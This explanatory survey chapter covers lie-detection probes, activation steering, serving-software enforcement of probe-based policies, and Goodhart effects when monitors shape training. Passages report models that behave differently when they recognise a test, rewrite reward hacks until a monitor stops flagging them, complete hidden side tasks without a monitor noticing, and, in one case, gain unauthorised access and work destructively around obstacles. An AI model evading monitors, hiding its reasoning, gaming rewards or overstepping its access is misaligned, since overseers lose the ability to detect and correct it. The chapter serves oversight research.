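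*Telling FIBS* (2026) is the main evidence that some lie-detection probes transfer to kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Its probes were trained on falsehoods induced by the context, yet they reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods in every model but the smallest. They also did well on models with hidden goals, except for one that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63. A developer still has to test each probe on the kind of lie it is meant to detect, using the deployment threshold.

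### Detecting an error and repairing it

Even if a probe passes all these tests, pushing the model's activations in the direction it found only sometimes corrects the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for changing it. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which intervening did work. Researchers found a direction associated with refusal in several open models, and when they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests while their general abilities stayed about the same.

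*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. In its answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, recognised 65 of the hazards (45%). A linear probe on its activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

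Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. That figure comes from subtracting one measure from a different one, and the dataset probably inflates the probe's score. Physicians invented 132 of the hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A detector that only distinguished invented text from real messages would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

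The team then tried to correct these misses. On Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named concepts, they changed the concepts linked to each hazard. On Qwen, they amplified sparse autoencoder features. They also used two slightly different methods to push Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for recognised ones.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
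|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts suppressed (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts suppressed (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones. Of the sparse autoencoder's features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards, but amplifying the top 20 changed nothing. Only the strong steering vector was clearly worthwhile, and it left three-quarters of the errors in place. The team computed that vector from the same 144 hazards, so it may do worse on new ones.

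A formula in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) shows how detection and repair combine. It concerns corrections to factual claims, but the arithmetic applies to any automatic repair:

reduction in error rate = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·b

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and r is the share of flagged wrong answers that the repair fixes. The detector's false positive rate, f, is the share of correct answers that it flags, and b is the share of flagged correct answers that the repair breaks.

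In the best result in the table, steering repairs 24% of the wrong answers it is applied to (r = 0.24) and breaks 6% of the right ones (b = 0.06). Suppose a detector flags 95% of wrong answers (d = 0.95) and 5% of right ones (f = 0.05). If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the system repairs about 23 and breaks about 3, leaving about 80 wrong. A perfect detector would still leave 76, so improving the probe hardly helps. If only 10 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the system repairs about 2 and breaks about 30, so steering would make the service worse even though the signal is good.

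Correcting an answer can also replace one error with another. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) makes this point about agents choosing a tool. Steering an agent away from deleting a file achieves little if it overwrites the file instead. The paper therefore requires evidence that the new action is right, that decisions that were already right stay right, and that the gain isn't due to chance.

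The difference shows up in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a probe that triggers an intervention while a model writes medical answers. The intervention changed 25.03% of erroneous answers into safe or uncertain ones, but only 12.58% became safe. It also altered some answers that were already safe.

Goel and colleagues got mixed results too. When their probe flagged a likely error, they tried telling the model to recheck its work or having it redo the previous step. Both methods introduced about as many wrong answers as they corrected. Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score worked better. On Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected four wrong answers and introduced none. This method uses the probe to choose among outputs and doesn't change the activations, so it can work even if the probe's direction has no causal effect on the model's output.

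### What steering does to other abilities

Steering adds a fixed direction to activations that the model also uses for other purposes, so it may damage other abilities. Researchers have mostly checked for such damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and their results differ widely. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that weak steering along moral concepts lowered the score by at most 2.25 percentage points in 11 models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, while another kept it within about 3 points of the original.

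The 16-point loss came from false positives. The method steers the model only when a token's activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in this model the activations of ordinary neutral tokens fell there too. Steering on those tokens made the model worse at answering exam questions. In a pause-and-check system, the same kind of false positive would delay a user.

A stable exam score doesn't rule out other damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steered models became easier to jailbreak while their exam scores typically moved by less than 5%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 when researchers asked for the same trait in a prompt. The steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two ways of prompting.

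It's also hard to guess which behaviours will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) maps how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours in three models. The obvious predictor, similarity between steering directions, explains at most 23% of the coupling between behaviours. The paper offers a method that ranks likely side effects in advance, which developers could use to decide what to test.

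Whether steering is worth this trouble depends on the alternatives. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma models and finds no activation-steering method that dominates a plain prompt, although some weak steering slightly improved other abilities. According to the subtitle of *AxBench* (2025), even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses that benchmark's ratings to argue that steering with sparse autoencoders can do better than simple baselines. A developer who wants a more cautious answer to the engineer's request should probably try asking the model for one first.

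### Steering as a measurement: Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers can also steer a model to learn about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

The team recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one from the other:

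v = activation(test) − activation(no test)

They built four such vectors. Two came from varied descriptions of test and non-test settings, one contrasted "testing" with "conversation", and one contrasted fiction with reality. During the tests, they subtracted one vector from the model's activations at a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 equals the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. Much higher strengths produced garbled or strange answers. As controls, they used vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

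Inhibiting the "testing" vector made the model mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more often in automated audits. The increase was largest for cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. With the vector inhibited, the model misbehaved more often than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but not more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects, even though those three vectors were supposed to capture much the same property.

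Misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Deception of users and sycophancy also stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of practical biology questions didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the tests are accurate. The irrelevant vectors had much less effect, which supports the claim that the relevant vectors influence the model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't settle what those vectors represent. The result would have been the same whether a vector represented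 "this is a test" or "this request is suspicious".

The intervention was also incomplete. The team used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't mention. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated explicit mentions of being tested, but the oracle still found signs of awareness fairly often. (The oracle's descriptions are an internal signal too, and they need the same scrutiny.)

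This much uncertainty is acceptable for a measurement. The team altered test conversations and published both readings, and no customer received a worse answer. Using the vector to steer responses to customers would require firmer evidence that it has the effect its label describes.

### The spam filter reply

An engineer could fairly object that most of this section sets too strict a standard. People judge a spam filter by how accurately it sorts mail, not by whether it has a concept of fraud. By the same measure, a probe that responds to the wrong property can still be a good one. Basu and colleagues' probe could be useful in this way if it still works on real messages, because the hospital could send every flagged case to a nurse without having to correct the model's answers.

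Cooney and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They consider it plausible that a lie detector can be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it only detects general misbehaviour, and call this the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that a lie detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, well out of reach of current methods.

The comparison with a spam filter holds when a misuse probe triggers a log entry, a review or a short pause. But a spam filter's mistakes are easier to reverse and to detect. Users can recover a lost message from the spam folder, and millions of them correct the filter every day, so its operator soon notices when it stops working. Confirmed attempts to build a weapon are rare, and users whose requests are refused can seldom prove they meant no harm, so the company may not find out for a long time if the correlation behind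 the probe breaks.

Severe potential harm can still justify acting on a correlation. Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that waiting for better evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They agree that weak evidence can justify precautions, but they oppose describing it as settled. By that standard, a company may block a request because it resembles requests for help building a biological weapon, but shouldn't tell the user or a regulator that its probe detected an intention to build one.

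This matters when the engineer asks for a reason. If the probe predicts well, it is true to tell her, "Your request resembles requests we have labelled as attacks." That may be enough for a refusal, since she can explain the context or apply for vetted access. A feature label from a sparse autoencoder, such as "malicious exploit", could be a more satisfying reason. But unless someone has tested the label, the explanation may be what *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls "explanation theater", a convincing story that fails under scrutiny.

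Her request's resemblance to an attacker's is a poor reason to suspend her, regardless of what the company may owe her by law. She can't rebut it, because the resemblance is real. She could respond to evidence about what she did, such as which server she targeted and whether its owner had agreed. A reviewer can use a probe score to decide where to look for that evidence, but still has to find it.

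## What the serving software must guarantee before a signal can enforce a rule

So far we have assumed that the score of 0.77 belongs to the security engineer's request. In a running service, software has to keep track of which score belongs to which request, because the model writes her answer in the same batch as answers for many other people. The software must also confirm that the probe has run before releasing her text. If the software is faulty, the service can refuse the wrong person or fail to refuse anyone, even when the probe is good.

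### Many users in one batch

A language model runs in steps, and at each step the graphics processor (GPU) reads the model's weights from memory. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) explains that one reading serves every request in the step. Companies therefore process many requests together, and a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers) produces the next token for each request.

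Answers in a batch end at different times, so serving engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, give each free place to a new request straight away. Engineers call this continuous batching. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 50-token answer that shares a batch with a 500-token one. If the software waited for the longer answer, the shorter one's place would sit idle for 450 steps.

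In a busy service, a probe receives many people's activations at once. In vLLM they arrive as one flat table with a row for each token. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes the last row, which works for checking a model with one prompt at a time, but with many users that row could belong to any of them.

Suppose a web designer's request is in row 2 of the batch and an attacker's is in row 3, and the probe keeps a running score for each row. When the designer's answer finishes, the engine moves the attacker's request to row 2 and puts a student's new request in row 3. If the scores stay with the rows, the attacker's request gets the designer's low score and the student's gets the attacker's high one.

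Swapping the scores of two requests is a nuisance if the scores are only logged. An analyst who finds a high score beside a question about essay structure can see that something went wrong, and a few swapped entries barely change the monthly statistics. But if the score decides who gets an answer, the system refuses the student who asked about the essay and gives the attacker an exploit, and the software reports no error in either case.

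### Keeping evidence with its request

Zhang and colleagues built Language Model Security Modules (LMSM) to prevent this kind of failure. The name comes from Linux Security Modules, which let administrators plug different access rules into the operating system, which then enforces them. In LMSM, the interchangeable parts are "backends", such as probes or sparse autoencoders, and the operator's rules about their scores. A shared layer keeps evidence with its request, runs the checks that the policy declares, and releases text only when those checks allow it.

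LMSM stores each request's evidence under the request's identifier instead of its row in the batch. It creates an empty record when a request enters the batch and deletes the record when the request finishes. The team tested this by submitting 852 prompts twice each, in many runs where requests constantly joined, left and changed rows. In 37,488 request executions, no evidence or decision reached the wrong request.

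They then removed both precautions and left the probes and rules unchanged. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed. The service released 878 responses to prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that the same policy had refused with the precautions in place. Ordinary batching caused this without any attack. Many of the 878 responses were probably harmless, since the model without enforcement gave a harmful answer to only 39.4% of HarmBench prompts. But the operator's policy was to block them, and the operator had no sign that the policy had stopped working.

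Even with correct filing, decisions aren't fully repeatable. Under vLLM's default settings, the GPU's arithmetic varies slightly depending on which requests share a batch. Two copies of the same prompt received different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. An engineer whose request scores close to the threshold could be refused an exploit and then given it five minutes later, and staff who investigate her complaint might not be able to reproduce the refusal. vLLM offers a slower mode without this effect, in which all 5,964 pairs matched.

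### Proving that the check ran

Serving engines save time by skipping work. They can replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, without running the Python code in which researchers usually attach a probe. They can also reuse stored results when many prompts begin the same way. A team that turns on such an optimisation may disable the probe without getting an error message. The log then shows no flags, just as it would if the probe were running and had found nothing.

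Researchers usually avoid the problem by disabling CUDA graphs, but this slows the service. When Zhang and colleagues ran a policy this way, throughput fell to between 35% and 49% of normal. LMSM instead puts the activation read inside the recorded graph, along with the current step number. The evaluation compares that number with the one it expects, so a missed read causes a mismatch.

At the end of each request, LMSM records one of three outcomes:

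- completed: every declared check ran
- not reached: the answer ended before the check was due
- failed: a check was due but didn't run, or its evidence was missing

In the middle case, which is easy to overlook, nothing has broken but the answer ends before the policy checks it. One of the team's policies, Checkpoint, evaluates its rules once, after 64 tokens. If the engineer asks for a single command, the answer may end after 20. The operator must decide in advance whether to release such unchecked answers.

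To test the record, the team removed the activation reading from 384 requests and one observation from each of 32 others. In all 416 cases, the user would have seen only the fixed refusal message. LMSM also refused to start in each of 11 unsupported configurations.

### Holding the answer back

A check can't block text that has already reached the user. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes an optional mode for OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft, in which filters run while the text streams to the user. Microsoft guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is enough room for a short exploit. In the documentation's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the opening words arrive before the filter stops the stream.

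LMSM holds the entire response until the model has finished, so a refusal can discard all of it, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer would take 40 seconds to appear, and a 16,384-token response, the limit in the team's tests of harmful prompts, would take about five and a half minutes.

As a compromise, the software can release a response in pieces as each one passes its checks. Microsoft's default mode does this. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default and notes that it adds some delay. LMSM's design would also allow it, since each token has to wait only for the checks that cover it. Its Anytime policy evaluates after every token and intervenes after a median of 14 tokens. However, a refusal partway through a response helps only if the tokens already released were harmless.

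### Applying a policy and recognising harm

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates the probability that a system detects a problem from the probability that it acts on the detection. If the second is measured among detected cases, then

probability of stopping a violation = p(detect) × p(enforce | detected)

Wang found that, by default, every agent framework tested nearly always carried out an action even after receiving a safety flag, so even a perfect detector would have prevented almost no unsafe actions.

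LMSM aims to bring the second factor to 1. The first factor still depends on the probe and can fall when the company updates the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the first factor separately on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with probes for 15 kinds of harm. WildJailbreak consists of disguised harmful requests, and the team used its separate training examples to fit the probes. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that look dangerous.

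| | No enforcement | Checkpoint | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 39.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 43.2% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 0.8% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

These reductions are large, but their size depends on which model judges the responses. The main judge was a moderation model from Meta. HarmBench's own classifier was stricter and rated 50.1% of responses harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with Checkpoint.

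The 3.1% on XSTest amounts to about eight refusals, up from two. More worryingly for a real service, Checkpoint also intervened on 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests, almost all of them open-ended. At that rate, the earlier hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges would have about 220,000 interventions, which few companies would accept without a second check.

Checkpoint uses little extra computing power. Every backend kept at least 96% of normal throughput, including a transcoder on Qwen3-4B and a sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma-3-4B. A text filter on the finished answer made fewer false refusals than Checkpoint but let through about twice as much harmful content. Using both let through less harmful content than either alone, although that gain depends on the two making different mistakes.

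LMSM's copyright rules show how a system can apply a policy correctly without preventing much harm. Using two rules in each feature-based policy, the system refused 94% to 97% of requests for the text of books and songs. But when Qwen3-4B was allowed to answer those requests, a classifier found that only 1.4% of its answers reproduced the text. An operator may still want to forbid the requests, but shouldn't count each refusal as an infringement prevented.

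Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their policies withstand people who adapt to the detector. They cite earlier work in which inputs written to fool a particular monitor got past it, and they treat resistance to such inputs as a property of each backend. The 3.3% applies to a fixed benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how the probe would perform against someone who studies it and keeps trying.

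The study also covers only single requests, without conversation history or tools, and assumes that the operator and the serving software are trustworthy. It excludes attacks that only slow or stop the service. LMSM doesn't yet support splitting a model across several GPUs, which the largest models need. According to the study, published accounts of probes in production, including those from Anthropic and Google, don't describe how the services handle the three duties. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the services perform them.

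Software can also run the wrong check. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs act on a model's reply. It found checks before and after the model call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% enforced everything the task required. One program ran any code it found in the reply without checking whether anyone had approved it.

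### What happens when a check fails

A fail-closed system withholds the output when a check doesn't run, and a fail-open system releases it. LMSM fails closed. Microsoft documented that its content filter fails open, so if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response includes an error message. Developers can check for that message and withhold the text themselves, but an attacker with direct access can also use it to learn when to send a request the filter would normally block.

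The cost formula from the discussion of thresholds also applies here. When the check is down, there is no score, so the probability that a request is harmful is just the base rate, one in 100,000 in the hypothetical service. Refusing is then worthwhile only if

B > 99,999 × C

where B is again the harm prevented and C the cost of a wrong refusal. With the earlier cost of 200 units, B must exceed about 20 million, far above the 10,000 assigned to an exploit. But during a short outage most people can try again later. If that lowers C to 5, B has to exceed only about 500,000, and failing closed makes sense for the severe harms that the same discussion valued at 1,000,000.

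So a company might reasonably let its filter for rude language fail open and its filter for biological weapons fail closed. But the calculation depends on outages happening at random. If attackers can cause an outage, or can tell when one has begun, harmful requests will be much more common than one in 100,000 while it lasts.

Stopping everything can be dangerous in other settings. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by a language model, fails closed for ordinary actions but authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help. It also warns against letting the robot carry out the model's unchecked commands when the component that checks them crashes.

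Agents can create this kind of bypass by themselves. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) made protection services fail while agents were working and found that some agents kept working without the protection. Neither explicit failure notices nor cryptographically signed evidence reliably stopped them. A company therefore needs to enforce the protection requirement in software that the agent can't bypass.

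Failing closed doesn't help when a check runs and gives the wrong answer. *Governed MCP* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, explicitly limits its fail-closed rule to unavailable checks, so the rule doesn't cover a well-formed score that is wrong with high confidence. To guard against such scores, the system checks each model's calibration at startup and relies on a further layer of safeguards.

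### New ways for the whole service to stop

A check that every request must pass can take down the whole service. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began failing to deliver that traffic. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change in database permissions had put duplicate entries into a file for its bot detection system, doubling the file's size.

ilert's *Postmortem Library* records what happened next. The file exceeded a hard limit, and Cloudflare's newer servers returned errors. The older ones kept running but gave visitors a bot score of zero, which produced false positives for customers who enforced rules on that score. A customer who only logged the scores on those older servers would have had some bad data. No language model was involved, but a probe's weights and thresholds also reach the servers as files, and a faulty one could cause either failure.

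Checks can also form a queue. Governed MCP handles about 2.8 tool calls a second on a model with 7 billion parameters, because each call waits for the one before it. If 50 agents called a tool at the same moment, the last would wait about 18 seconds. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies attacks that overload the guardrail instead of evading it.

One protection is to run the check separately from the model, so that a crash in the check doesn't disturb the model. *Trust The Typical* (2026) built a text guardrail into vLLM this way. The model keeps producing text after such a crash, so the operator still has to decide whether the release software holds that text, which makes users wait, or releases it unchecked, which means the service fails open.

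### Which rules a check can guarantee

Even flawless software can guarantee only certain rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that allow or block an agent's action before it takes effect. Such a gate can guarantee a rule without disturbing compliant agents only if every violation happens at a definite action and the gate can recognise that action from its records. Computer scientists call a rule that meets the first condition a safety property.

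The rule "Transfer at most $1,000 a day to any recipient" meets both conditions. The gate keeps a running total and blocks any transfer that would push it over the limit. The rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" also meets both conditions.

A gate can't enforce the rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't retrieve the money. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. The rule is never definitely broken, because the confirmation could still arrive later.

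*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) handles such rules by estimating the risk of a future violation and intervening early. This reduced violations in the paper's experiments, but the risk estimates can be wrong.

A deadline, such as "confirm every payment within 24 hours", would make the violation definite. But the violation would then happen because time passes, which no gate can prevent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) builds on a distinction by Basin and colleagues between events that a monitor can suppress or insert and events that it can only observe. The software can enforce the deadline if it can send the confirmation itself, but if the confirmation has to come from a bank, the software can only record that the confirmation is late.

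An AI service can control whether it releases text or executes a tool call. It can only observe the arrival of a prompt or a probe's score, and it usually can't observe what a user does with a copied exploit. A gate can therefore guarantee that no text leaves after the score passes 0.9, but not that the model never represents a harmful plan in its activations.

That is still weaker than guaranteeing that no working exploit leaves. Ray's result assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. When a fallible judge answers them, the gate can offer only a statistical guarantee, which requires data. Ray calibrated 23 AI judges on a test set with 35 violations, using half of the set at a time. When the guaranteed miss rate was set to at most 5%, every judge blocked everything. This reflects the sample size more than the judges, because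 the standard method needs at least 19 violations in the calibration data to certify a 5% miss rate, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Blocking also affects what an agent does next. Ray ran 949 agent episodes that included attempted attacks, with and without a gate. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without that gate and 5 succeeded only with it. In those five cases, the agent proposed a different action after a refusal, and the gate let the attack through.

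## How enforcement changes the model and the evidence

A company usually tests a probe on a model trained without that probe. Once the company uses the probe to decide which answers users see, the probe's scores may also influence how it trains the next model and which version it releases. If they do, the company is applying the probe to behaviour that the scores helped select, and the earlier test results may no longer hold. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

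A refusal alone doesn't cause this, because refusing the security engineer, however often, doesn't change the model's weights. The signal has to feed back into training, either directly as part of the reward or indirectly through what happens to flagged cases.

### How a signal selects behaviour

On the direct route, developers subtract the probe's score from the reward:

reward = task result − λ × score

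Here λ sets how much the score counts. A model can increase its reward by giving up the behaviour the probe is meant to find, or by keeping the behaviour and changing the activations the probe reads, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

The indirect route needs no such formula. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks during training. It works honestly in 900, and half of those succeed. In 90 it uses a kind of cheating that a detector catches, and in the other 10 it uses a kind that the detector misses. Cheating would always pass the tests, but the system stops every attempt the detector catches, so those earn no reward. Suppose also that each round of training makes a kind of attempt more common in proportion to its average reward.

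The detectable cheating disappears after one round. But hidden cheating earns twice as much reward as honest work, so its ratio to honest work doubles each round, from 10:900 at the start to 1,280:900 after seven rounds. By then the agent cheats in 59% of its attempts, up from 10%. The detector's score was never part of the reward, yet the share of cheating it catches has fallen from 90% to zero.

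The outcome depends on how much reward each kind of attempt gets. If hidden cheating succeeded only 40% of the time, less often than honest work, training would eliminate it too, and the detector would have worked as intended. This example also simplifies real training, where discouraging one kind of cheating may discourage the other.

Developers can apply the same pressure by choosing between models. If they train 20 versions and release the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the best behaved, or its misbehaviour may be the hardest for the detector to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it.

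Experiments have found that models trained against a detector can keep the behaviour while the detector goes quiet.

Anthropic also tested how well one of its monitors withstands a deliberate search for weaknesses. The monitor reviews training episodes for reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. It flagged about 90% of the tested hacks often enough for them to count as severe issues. The team then took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to make the hacks less noticeable. All of them still counted as severe after one rewrite, but about 40% no longer did after up to 50 rewrites with the monitor's reasoning available between rounds. Anthropic considers the test with repeated rewrites unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. That is reasonable, but it means the monitor's good results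 depend on Anthropic continuing not to train against it.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

The best-known rule of this kind is the usual advice to let monitors read a model's chain of thought but show graders only its actions and answer. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the model's reasoning and penalises a plan to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing the plan down.

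*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites it for the concern that this opportunity could be destroyed by a change in reinforcement learning rewards or by new architectures in which models reason without words.

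A company that relies heavily on such monitoring has more to lose, and OpenAI has announced that it is expanding the practice.

Anthropic says it doesn't train against any monitor that reads the chain of thought or activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. In the first, which was deliberate or at least known, filters that could read the reasoning had screened some training transcripts from earlier models. The second was an error in the training software.

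The rule closes the direct route but not the indirect one, because Anthropic still acts on what its monitors find. To limit the damage, it follows the usual machine learning practice of separating training, validation and test sets. Its main oversight (audits, and monitoring during training and use) serves as the test set, and staff don't tune fixes against it. When this oversight reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate evaluation that recreates the problem and try their fixes on that. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the oversight nor the evaluation.

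Anthropic followed this approach when early internal users found Mythos Preview gaining access it shouldn't have and working destructively around obstacles. The company added training exercises that penalised this behaviour, without testing them repeatedly against its evaluations. The exercises also gave no reward for completing the task, which removes the advantage that let hidden cheating spread in the invented example, where it received more reward than honest work. Other training still rewards success, so this reduces the incentive to cheat but doesn't eliminate it.

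### When the rule fails by accident

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Four months later, it disclosed that a software error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

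It wasn't the first such exposure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists two more. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice at all.

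Redwood estimates that somebody inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the 8% error. The chance that all 100 samples miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If an error affected only 0.01% of samples, however, the same inspection would catch it only about 1% of the time. Redwood suggests that a better test for such cases is to alter only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changes. A company can run this test automatically on every training environment.

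Anthropic doesn't know how much the 8% error changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. One evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the difference can't be attributed to the error alone.

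In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI later reported that it had made a similar mistake. It had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect such exposures automatically, and found graders that could read the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader handled about 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

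OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores the graders gave and the model's score on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score.

Redwood mostly agrees, and says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is an effect too rare for either measurement to detect. Suppose the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those. That is 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high), but a large training run may contain enough of them to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Its reasoning would look as open as before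 on ordinary tasks. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

Even if a company never accidentally grades its models' reasoning, that reasoning can become less informative. Training on final answers can change how a model reasons, and new models partly learn from the output of older ones. Redwood therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on accidental grading. It suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because training on answers has changed how they reason.

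The same kind of accident could be harder to notice with an activation probe than with written reasoning, where a person can at least compare what two models wrote and see that something has gone missing.

### Whether to train on internal signals

Some AI safety researchers call any use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research into the technique but leaves open whether companies should use it on their most advanced models.

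Several methods fit that description. The most forceful adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, and calculates how each weight in the model should change to lower the loss. For the engineer's request, moving the activation directly against the probe's weights, from (0.8, −1.2, 2.0) to about (0.11, −1.54, 0.97), cuts the score from 0.77 to 0.23. This calculation doesn't require the exploit to change, and the model may be able to carry the same information in a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

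A less direct method uses the score only as a reward. Training then makes answers that score badly less likely, but it doesn't calculate which changes to the activations would improve the score. Developers can also modify activations during training, for instance by adding a steering vector or removing an unwanted direction.

The first argument for such methods is that some goals are hard to specify through behaviour. A model may answer honestly only because it recognised a test, and that answer reads the same as any other honest answer, though the activations may differ. The second argument is that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers already do this with behaviour. The post finds no fundamental reason why internals should be off limits, but whether they should be depends on facts that nobody has established.

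The post also argues that training tends to take the easiest path. The probe therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if good behaviour would earn nearly as much reward, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. The same condition decided whether hidden cheating spread or died out in the invented example.

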